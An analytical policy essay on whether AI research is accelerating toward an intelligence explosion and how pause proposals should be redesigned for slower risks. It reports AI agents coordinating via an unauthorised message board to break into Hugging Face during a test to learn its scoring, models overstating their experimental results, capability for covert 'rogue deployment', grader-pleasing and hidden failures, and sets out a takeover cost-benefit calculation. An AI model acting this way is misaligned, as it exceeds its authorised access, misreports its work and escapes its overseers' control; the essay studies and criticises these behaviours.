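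A steady doubling time is easy to misread, because the same proportional increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but recent progress is on longer tasks, where those that take humans more time are also harder for AI.

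Data on real work are a bigger problem for the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google. So a model projected from benchmarks to complete 33-hour tasks would complete tasks of about one hour in real work at OpenAI. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

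These numbers are consistent with METR's assessment of Anthropic. A company can get a lot of use out of an assistant that works reliably for only an hour at a time if people keep telling it what to do next. But full automation would require AI to decide what to do next by itself, and the results on that ability are mixed.

Experiment design is one of AI's strengths. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so coding skill gave no model an advantage. Each run stopped after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The study compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem, drawing on 24 experts, with at least two per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the experts using 2.3 times less experimental computing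 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

This ability is accelerating by one measure but not by another. Measured by computing saved, the best models' advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. Measured by final scores, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no change in the trend. The two measures can diverge because extra computing usually brings diminishing returns. If doubling the computing adds only half a point to a score, a model that scores one point higher has saved three quarters of the computing. Small score improvements near the top of the scale can therefore appear as rapid growth in computing saved.

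Models do worse at choosing what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree. Human researchers picked the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

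In October 2026 Epoch AI ran a test closer to what strong self-improvement requires. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods themselves.

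One training method is a small sample, and even human researchers rarely produce a major advance on request. Still, the pattern across these tests fits what Epoch AI found in April. Three of its four measures of AI capabilities showed a recent acceleration, but all three concentrated on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. Unless AI companies find a way to train models to choose research directions, human judgement will limit progress even after AI does all the coding. If they do find one, that limit could disappear quickly.

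### The strong form

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who researches intelligence explosions, treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that this automation would lead to an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each part of a loop to work well enough: better AI must provide more research labour, more labour must produce more research, and more research must produce better AI.

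Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than it seemed. The second is the most doubtful. Some economists expected a shortage of computing power to stop extra labour from achieving much. A doubled pace seems to rule that out, but the shortage could still set in later. Davidson also assumes here that only labour growth has sped up. If Tadepalli is right that research compute has expanded to match, the case against the economists is weaker.

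The growth model from the beginning, in which r measures how much research improves software, shows how much this link matters. That model assumed that twice the workforce does twice the research. With a fixed stock of chips and Greenblatt's exponent for labour, the second equation becomes:

dR/dt = A^0.55

Growth now runs away only if 0.55 × r is greater than 1, so r must exceed about 1.8. Even at r = 2, growth takes about 29 years to run away, compared with 41 months in the earlier case, where the first doubling took a year.

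In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That median is above the threshold of 1 for an explosion when computing power is no obstacle, but below the threshold of 1.8 that applies if computing power limits research as much as Greenblatt's formula implies. If an estimate of r already allows for scarce chips, the threshold is 1. Computing power may also limit research less than the formula suggests, because better software lets the same chips run more experiments, and companies keep buying chips.

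Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give compute an even larger role. In their model, time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, a doubling that now takes 3.6 months would take 7.2. The model is useful to people who already doubt the strong form, but it isn't evidence that they are right, because they share its starting assumption that software alone can't cause an explosion.

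METR has measured only one doubling, which isn't enough to predict what happens next. The table shows how much progress AI would make over the next three years, expressed in years of progress at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | First year | Second year | Third year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| It rises to three times and stops | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
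| It doubles every year | 4 | 8 | 16 | 28 |

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which is faster than anything in the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes a similar view and emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence for the last row, or something faster, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion, which is closer to the first two rows, but he says we can't handle even that pace.

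It is therefore still reasonable to think the strong form is less likely than not. It requires AI to become good at choosing research directions and not to be held back much by chips, and neither condition has been met yet. But ruling it out is much harder to defend than it was when ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*. Greenblatt, who follows the subject more closely than almost anyone, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

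### How far ahead is the leader?

The leading companies' public models are very close in capability. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equaled a little over four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

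None of these leads looks like a decisive strategic advantage. If Anthropic had started level with OpenAI and improved twice as fast for a year, it would now be ahead by a year of OpenAI's progress. The public scores show no such lead. OpenAI may have sped up too, or benchmark scores may exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration. Either explanation counts against the idea that one company is already pulling far ahead of the rest.

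But Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models they haven't released, and can run them with something like 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary customer can. Two companies' public models could be equally capable while one company had a large private lead. Unreleased models also mattered in METR's data from Anthropic, where they made the acceleration hard to dismiss.

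The length of a company's lead in months is also a poor measure of its power. A four-month lead might give almost no advantage if progress stays slow, but a large one if the leader's systems start doing a year's research every month. A company could be years ahead on benchmarks and still be unable to defeat an army or stop its own government from taking its data centres. Open-weight models reduce the chance that one company controls AI, but downloading a model doesn't provide the chips needed to run millions of copies.

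At present, it is more reasonable to reject decisive strategic advantage than strong self-improvement, but only for someone who also doubts strong self-improvement. For someone who expects research to speed up tenfold next year, a tie in November is weak evidence that no one will gain a decisive advantage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused serious trouble that did not depend on either premise. During a computer security test, they coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined an attack. METR investigated and thought they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

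The agents broke into another company for a fairly petty purpose. They weren't building better AI, and they were far from ruling anyone.

This local loss of control shouldn't have come as a complete surprise. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

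The incident bears on Karnofsky's argument that huge numbers of human-level AIs could defeat humanity together. The argument had two weak points, the assumptions that the copies could coordinate and that they would want to overthrow humanity. The incident supports the first assumption, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated without anybody telling them to. It provides little support for the second, because cheating on a test is very different from wanting to run the world. Companies also learned of the break-in and could respond to it, whereas in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs win before anyone can stop them.

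### Would AI want to improve itself, or to take over?

Salib argues that a capable AI would fear a more capable successor, but this offers limited reassurance, because evidence from Anthropic shows that its models are already speeding up work on their successors. Any reason they may have to refuse hasn't stopped them. They may not yet be capable enough to recognize the danger, or it may not matter to them, since a model whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing by being replaced.

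If Salib is right about later systems, the feedback loop could weaken just as AI became able to run it without people. But that would require an AI that understands its own interests and acts on them against its developer's wishes. Self-improvement would then slow because the AI was out of control, which is not the safe outcome that a sceptic about fast takeover has in mind. The AI's reluctance to build a successor could also be temporary, because it would have less reason to hold back once it learned how to give the successor its own goals.

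A more basic doubt concerns the claim, central to PauseAI's takeover argument, that an AI will probably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Even if power does help with most possible goals, this is weaker evidence than it seems of how an actual AI will behave, because developers don't pick goals at random. They train models on particular tasks, and although training can produce the wrong goals, those goals may be quite unlike a random sample. An AI that has learned to please its grader, for example, may pursue high scores and little else.

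Even an AI that would find power useful has to weigh a takeover attempt against cooperating with people. Suppose it can expect to get 95% of what it wants by cooperating, while a successful takeover would get it 100% and a failed one nothing. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 95%. If cooperating would get it only 5%, it should try whenever its chance is above 5%.

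This comparison suggests that the second premise affects whether an AI would attempt a takeover, as well as whether it could succeed. A system that could dominate everyone might try even if it were nearly satisfied with what it had, because trying would carry little risk, while a system with equally strong rivals would usually do better to bargain. If no AI has a decisive strategic advantage, fewer goals would lead to an attempted takeover, so PauseAI's second premise, that some AI will attempt one, is less secure.

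The critique is a good reason to doubt that takeover is nearly certain, but loss of control is still worth worrying about. OpenAI's agents broke the rules because they found that doing so would help with an ordinary goal, and they didn't need a love of power to do it. An AI may also misjudge its chances of success, and with millions of copies running, a few bad judgements could do a lot of damage.

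### Would a three-year window change anything?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in its essay "The Problem" that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals of its own, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would cause human extinction. One commenter objected that this conclusion relies on a very fast takeoff, and that a three-year window would change the analysis.

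Three years would give people more chance to learn and respond than three weeks. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times in three years, and AI would go from doing tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours to doing tasks that take about fourteen working years. Developers would see many generof models in that time. They could learn how each one misbehaves, use it to study the next one, and perhaps frighten governments into acting. But regulation can take most of three years. The American agency that regulates lenders took two and a half years to produce its main mortgage rule.

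Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that engineers can test their safety methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough. This argument applies whatever the speed of a takeover, because engineers with more time would still have to rely on methods they had tested only on weaker AI.

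They are right that slowness alone is no protection, but they understate how much it can help. If progress is more gradual, the last harmless model will be more like the first dangerous one, so tests on the harmless model will give better evidence that a safety method will still work. People could also use other AI systems, which would have improved in the meantime, to monitor a new model that seemed suspicious. Whether that makes extinction unlikely depends on whether the monitoring systems can be trusted, and the agents that cooperated in July are a reason to be careful about assuming they can.

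Three years also fits the strong form of self-improvement, which allows for "a few years", so the commenter and the Institute disagree mostly about how fast a fast takeover would be. The commenter's objection is much stronger for someone who expects the same progress to take thirty years, because governments would have time to write rules, see them fail and write better ones. The Institute could then argue only that nobody can learn to control superintelligence by practising on anything weaker, and thirty years of practice would test that claim much more severely than three.

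## Which demands need redesign, and for which risks

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how AI could cause a catastrophe even if nobody comes to dominate the world and change stays slow enough for people to keep up. Ordinary harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, could make one another worse until the total is catastrophic. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to explore, and mostly leaves out the ways AI could help, such as improving cyber defence.

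Most of PauseAI's and ControlAI's demands target the stage when a lab trains a dangerous model. Several of the slower risks arise later, when people use existing models. A demand whose justification depends on a fast takeover therefore often needs to target a different stage as well as set a different number.

### Four slower risks

Misuse is the most familiar of these risks. A language model could advise a group that wants a biological weapon but lacks the expertise to make one, or help criminals break into the computer systems of hospitals and power grids. Bales gives the example of the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. AI could make such attacks more frequent and let more people launch them.

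Concentration of power is a danger even when AI does exactly what its owner wants. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be very effective in domestic politics. Much weaker AI could also help a ruler become a dictator by replacing police officers and soldiers who might refuse orders.

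*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, leaders have less reason to give people what they want, and people have less power to insist. This could happen even if every AI followed its instructions. A mild version already exists in states that rely on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less.

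In a slow loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intentions in small ways that nobody catches until too much depends on those systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, and its example starts with AI displacing workers. Distinguishing loss of control from gradual disempowerment helps because better-behaved AI would prevent only the first. Slowness may not help much if, as Kokotajlo warns, a misaligned AI hides its failures.

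A sensible rule looks different for each risk.

| Risk | What the rule targets | What triggers it | Where it applies | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Help with weapons or hacking | Tests of what people can do with the model | Release, with protection from theft once training ends | When defences catch up |
| Concentration of power | Control of powerful AI by a few people | Who wants to use the AI, and for what | Use | Never, though a legislature can approve particular uses |
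| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that stop needing people | Measures of how much AI earns, spends and decides | Use | When people have another secure source of influence |
| Slow loss of control | AI that staff can't check or stop | Failed shutdown drills and errors that staff miss | Training and use inside the lab | When inspectors find that control works, one model at a time |

Only slow loss of control calls for rules on training itself.

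For concentration of power, LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests a model in which Congress would prohibit certain government uses of AI by default and then approve individual systems by passing a law for each, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. Approving one system would leave the prohibition in place for the rest. The rule would not need to expire, because some people will always want too much power.

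The trigger for action against gradual disempowerment is harder to choose, because the economy can look healthy throughout. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American GDP goes to workers. Suppose AI doubles GDP while labour's share falls to 30%. Workers as a whole earn the same as before, but their share of all income has halved, and they have lost much of their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues propose new statistics to track this, including AI's own share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. If these rose too far, governments could require human decisions in important matters, tax AI revenue, or limit what AI systems may own.

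Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around limits that cost them more money. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. So it is impossible to say how long the rules would have to last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this kind of scenario, observes that the scenario's proponents assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so somebody who expects AI to stall soon can worry about it less.

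For slow loss of control, the trigger should take account of how freely an AI acts, as Aguirre's test of autonomy, generality and intelligence does. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that developers of AI that scores high on all three pay for any harm it causes, even if they weren't negligent, and that developers of more limited systems get some protection from lawsuits. It would also cap the compute that developers use to train AI and to run it. The cap on compute for running AI is one of the few proposals that address Karnofsky's worry about hundreds of millions of AI copies.

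### What each demand would have to become

For each of the campaigns' demands that did not hold up or needed different terms, the next table shows the version that would suit each risk. "Little use" means no version of the demand would do much about that risk.

| Demand | Misuse | Concentration of power | Gradual disempowerment | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^25 FLOP | Test for dangerous abilities | Little use | Little use | No stronger model until staff can control this one |
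| No AIs improving AIs | Little use | Publish how far labs have automated research | Little use | Limit unsupervised research |
| Cap on general intelligence | Limit particular abilities | Limit who controls AI, and for what | Limit what AI may decide and own | Limit autonomy too |
| Limits on publishing algorithms | Withhold a few dangerous results | Conflicts with the aim | Little use | Show the methods to outside researchers |
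| Limits on chips | Little use, since small models can be dangerous | Apply them to the leaders too | Limit how much work AI can do | Limit how many copies can run |
| One international laboratory | Several labs with strict security | Conflicts with the aim | Little use | Share safety research |
| Foreign veto over safe superhuman AI | Little use | Approval by each country's own legislature | Approval by each country's own legislature | Little use |
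| Twenty-year or permanent term | Until defences catch up | No expiry | No expiry, but regular reviews | Until control works |
| Worldwide membership | As many countries as possible | Each country can start alone | The main trading rivals | Countries that can train frontier models |

The last row partly supports PauseAI's demand that every UN member sign. A terrorist could use a stolen model almost anywhere, so nearly every country needs to help control dangerous biological materials. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that if only some countries gave up the profits of replacing people with AI, people might end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies. Rules on use therefore need their own fairly wide agreement among countries that compete for trade.

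The American bill from Sanders and Casar would change in the same way. Its pause on training above 10^25 operations belongs in the first row, and its ban on systems that can automate AI research belongs in the second.

### Two clauses, rewritten

In substance, ControlAI's first prohibition in *A Narrow Path* is this:

> No AI produced by mathematical optimisation may considerably help to build or improve another.

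Without strong self-improvement, what remains of the case for it is that people could lose track of how labs build their models. A clause aimed at that risk might read:

> 1. Twice a year, every frontier developer reports what share of its AI research is done by AI systems without close human supervision. The regulator publishes the figures.
> 2. No AI system may change how a frontier model learns until a staff member has explained the change in writing and shown how to undo it.
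> 3. Each time the unsupervised share rises by ten percentage points, outside inspectors plant errors in the AI's work and count how many the staff catch. The share may not rise further until the staff pass the inspection.
> 4. The limits in 2 and 3 end for any kind of research in which the staff pass three inspections in a row, but the reports in 1 continue.

Under this clause, the rise at Anthropic from 1% to 26% in five months would have triggered two inspections.

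Inspectors plant errors because a signature is weak evidence that staff checked the work properly. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 changes a month, one change in 1,000 has a serious hidden flaw, and staff catch 95% of the flaws. Staff then miss one flaw about every 20 months. If the AI systems make 10,000 changes a month and staff catch the same proportion, they miss one every two months. The pass mark should therefore rise with the amount of work, even if the AI never speeds up its own improvement. A weakness of the test is that planted errors may be easier to find than errors an AI is trying to hide.

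Reporting and limits also fit the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would have an international body divide sensitive research into two classes. Under Article VIII, countries would monitor "controlled" research and give the body access to it, and they would prevent "banned" research. In a slow world, most automated AI research belongs in the controlled class. A regulator could still move a method into the banned class if staff repeatedly failed to check it.

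PauseAI's line on compute needs a bigger change. Its original clause amounts to this:

> Nobody may train a general AI system with more than 10^25 FLOP unless its safety can be guaranteed.

Rewritten for misuse, it might become:

> Before a developer uses or releases a new frontier model, or a smaller model that specialises in biology or hacking, outside testers check it for dangerous abilities. The testers compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the tools already on the market. The model crosses the line if it makes a serious biological or cyber attack substantially easier. A developer whose model crosses the line must guard it against theft, and may not release it or train a more capable one until the developer has removed the ability or shown that its safeguards hold. If the ability is hacking, hospitals, power companies and software makers may use the model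 for defence six months before anyone else. Each year the regulator takes an ability off the list of dangerous abilities if defences have made it no more dangerous than existing tools.

The third paragraph still includes a pause, but it applies to one developer at a time, and that developer can end it. Compute is still an easy way to decide which models count as frontier models, because a developer knows how much it will use before training starts. The limits in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have to fall as algorithms improved. A threshold based on abilities needs less adjustment, because testers measure what a model can do, however little compute it took to train.

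Testing has its own blind spot. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get help with a weapon and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be about 1%, because

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

so a model with that success rate would pass about one time in twenty. If 1,000 people with bad intentions then tried it, about ten might succeed. The regulator therefore has to set the line well below the level it really fears, which gives back some of the flexibility that the new clause was supposed to provide.

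### Where the demands conflict with the new aims

A rule that reduces one of the four risks can easily increase another. ControlAI's joint body, GUARD, is the clearest case if it becomes the only laboratory allowed to build the most advanced AI. People elsewhere would then have no rival model to check its AI's answers against. Kokotajlo, who fears a loss of control at least as much as ControlAI does, thinks a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible and wants other companies and countries to be able to catch up with the leaders.

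PauseAI's limit on publishing algorithms has a similar drawback, because it could widen the lead of whichever company discovers a better training method. Anthropic already withholds help with AI development from its rivals. Its documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development" (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic says it does this because the models can speed up their own development and it doesn't want to help the developers most willing to break its rules. The restriction may be prudent, but Anthropic's own researchers still get the help.

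A narrower limit would cover only results that would directly help someone build a weapon or hide a large training run. It would do less harm, especially if the regulator and researchers with no stake in the company could still see those results.

A halt on training also does nothing about models that companies have already trained. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would transform the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. Companies could still replace their staff with AI even if PauseAI won everything it asks for on training. Someone who mainly fears gradual disempowerment should want limits on use first, and those limits would be worth having even if nobody ever trained a better model.

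Slowing research can even speed up displacement. One of the smaller measures that Kokotajlo recommends would require AI companies to spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and only 20% on research and development. Suppose a lab now spends 60% on research. With Greenblatt's exponent for research compute, cutting that to a third would leave the lab's software progress at

(1/3)^0.45 ≈ 0.61

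of its former speed, if it had as many researchers as before. (If the researchers were AIs running on the same chips, progress would slow more.) But the compute for customers would double, from 40% to 80%, so the lab could sell twice as much AI labour. Kokotajlo would welcome this, because he would much rather see AI companies automate other jobs before their own. Kulveit and colleagues have reason to be less pleased.

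Governments may not be able to compensate people afterwards, either. If most citizens live on payments from the state, and the state depends on taxes from AI companies, citizens will need the government far more than it needs them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution moves the problem from the economy to politics. It may still be necessary, but it works best alongside rules like LawAI's, which make it harder for a government to govern without its citizens' consent.

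### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object to much of this redesign. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks, and inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press far more important. They therefore want governments to make society better at absorbing harm, which they call resilience, and to reject "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can get powerful AI. Nonproliferation includes requiring licences to build AI and banning models that anyone can download.

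"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation can't last, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, and that it creates new weaknesses. If thousands of products depend on a few approved models, one flaw affects them all, just as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies have the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to make them safer.

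*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) develops the point about misuse. Somebody who gets advice on pathogens from a chatbot still has to obtain materials, find equipment and learn skills that no text can teach. Governments can make each of those steps harder, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and this also works against terrorists who don't use AI. In computer security, tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have benefited from them more than attackers have. The American government once tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it, but it eventually gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

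This is a strong argument against one country trying to keep its models secret when its rivals are only months behind, but a weaker one against a worldwide limit on training, which would hold the rivals back too. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such a limit would fail as training got cheaper. They are probably right over twenty years, but the limit might hold for three or five, and defenders could use that time.

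The essays also underrate the harm AI systems can do before release. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system that takes its instructions too literally, or breaks rules to reach its goal, will fail in minor roles long before anyone trusts it with an important one. OpenAI's agents did fail in July 2026, but by attacking another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Resilience would have helped Hugging Face, and so would stricter rules at OpenAI.

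The AI Futures Project, the non-profit where Kokotajlo works, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It doubts that institutions will adopt AI as cautiously as they expect, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided on it. It also rejects the idea that governments can set speculative risks aside. In early March 2020, the prediction of a global Covid-19 pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, and countries that waited for proof lost time they badly needed. Even if the AI crisis is fifty years away, the reply argues, people will wish that somebody had prepared, as they now wish earlier doctors had prescribed fewer antibiotics.

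The argument is that preparing for the worse case does less harm than being caught unprepared. This is convincing for incident reports, whistleblower protection, emergency drills and independent tests, which would be a small burden if AI turns out to be ordinary and could matter enormously if it doesn't. The argument is much weaker for a twenty-year cap on AI's intelligence. If AI is ordinary, the cap would delay medicines and other benefits for a generation and might also entrench a few approved companies.

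The AI Futures Project disputes that last drawback. It says treaties and rules for large companies can reduce both the concentration of power and the risk from misaligned AI, because they hold back the leaders and leave smaller developers relatively better off. Whether they do depends on the design. A limit on the largest training runs holds back the leaders, while a licence that only three companies can afford favours them.

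The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies" because both sides want transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and international cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that good pre-release testing can give defenders time to prepare. They could therefore support most of the reporting in the first rewritten clause and the head start for defenders in the second, but probably not the power to stop a developer from training its next model.

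### A deal built around the explosion

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The story describes what its authors think governments should do, which they call Plan A. Axios' *First look* names Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen among the six authors.

PauseAI and ControlAI give many reasons for their demands but don't say how much those demands depend on a fast takeover. Plan A addresses that risk in the first of its four principles, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes as to "prohibit rapid intelligence explosions" that come from automating AI research. The other three are to make AI research transparent, spread AI widely, and ensure that countries can return to where they started if the deal collapses.

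*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by one of the writers of the group's earlier scenario, explains how the deal would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones. The plan's authors think they could find 98.5% of them.
2. The chips go to data centres that each country's inspectors can monitor.
3. Companies keep training better models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together.
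4. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the greatest human experts, and spend roughly ten years using it to work out how to align something smarter.

Without strong self-improvement, the first principle would prohibit something that can't happen. One of the three reasons to finish within a couple of decades would also no longer apply, namely that a country might use its hidden 1.5% of chips to start a secret intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The authors think this would take more than ten years. The other two reasons would remain. Treaties tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years, and cheaper training will eventually put dangerous AI within reach of a university laboratory.

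The fourth principle also loses most of its appeal. If the deal collapses, Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centres they have built since it was made, so that a hardware overhang doesn't speed up a renewed race. But if that race can't end in an intelligence explosion or in one side's victory, countries would be destroying expensive data centres for little gain.

Transparency does much better on this test. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the basic bargain: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Countries would then discuss anything that worried them and perhaps ban it. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should reveal everything except the trained models. This is almost the reverse of PauseAI's limit on publishing algorithms. Transparency suits a world without a fast takeover because outsiders could spot unsafe practices, and no company could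 secretly build its own loyalties into a model that millions of people rely on. It works less well against misuse, because anyone could use a published training method.

Plan A also avoids giving one body control. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did, and several companies would reach the ceiling at about the same time. This would protect against concentration of power better than a single laboratory would, though the United States and China would still have far more say than anyone else.

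A slow takeoff in AI could still leave one country dominant if AI made economies grow fast enough. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of one economy that grows by 150% a year and another that grows by 100%. After ten years the first has gained on the second by a factor of

(2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.3

and could crush it. With growth rates of 4% and 2%, the factor would be only about 1.2. Plan A would therefore restrict the fastest growth to special zones that all sides can monitor. Somebody who expects AI to add a percentage point or two to growth has no need of them.

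*Introducing Plan A* says that if the forecast is wrong and AI is heading only for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". It would matter, because an unnecessary deal would still cost money, delay useful technology, and give the two governments a great deal of power over computing. The paper also leaves out the cases in between, where AI progress never becomes explosive but AI slowly takes over most work.

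Plan A is weakest in those cases. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans in its scenario have jobs, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year. Plan A relies on open research, better advice from AI and competition between AI companies to keep politics honest. But people who live on a government payment can't threaten to strike, and the government no longer needs their taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a country like that would need firm limits on what AI may decide and own before the jobs disappeared, while its citizens still had the power to demand those limits.
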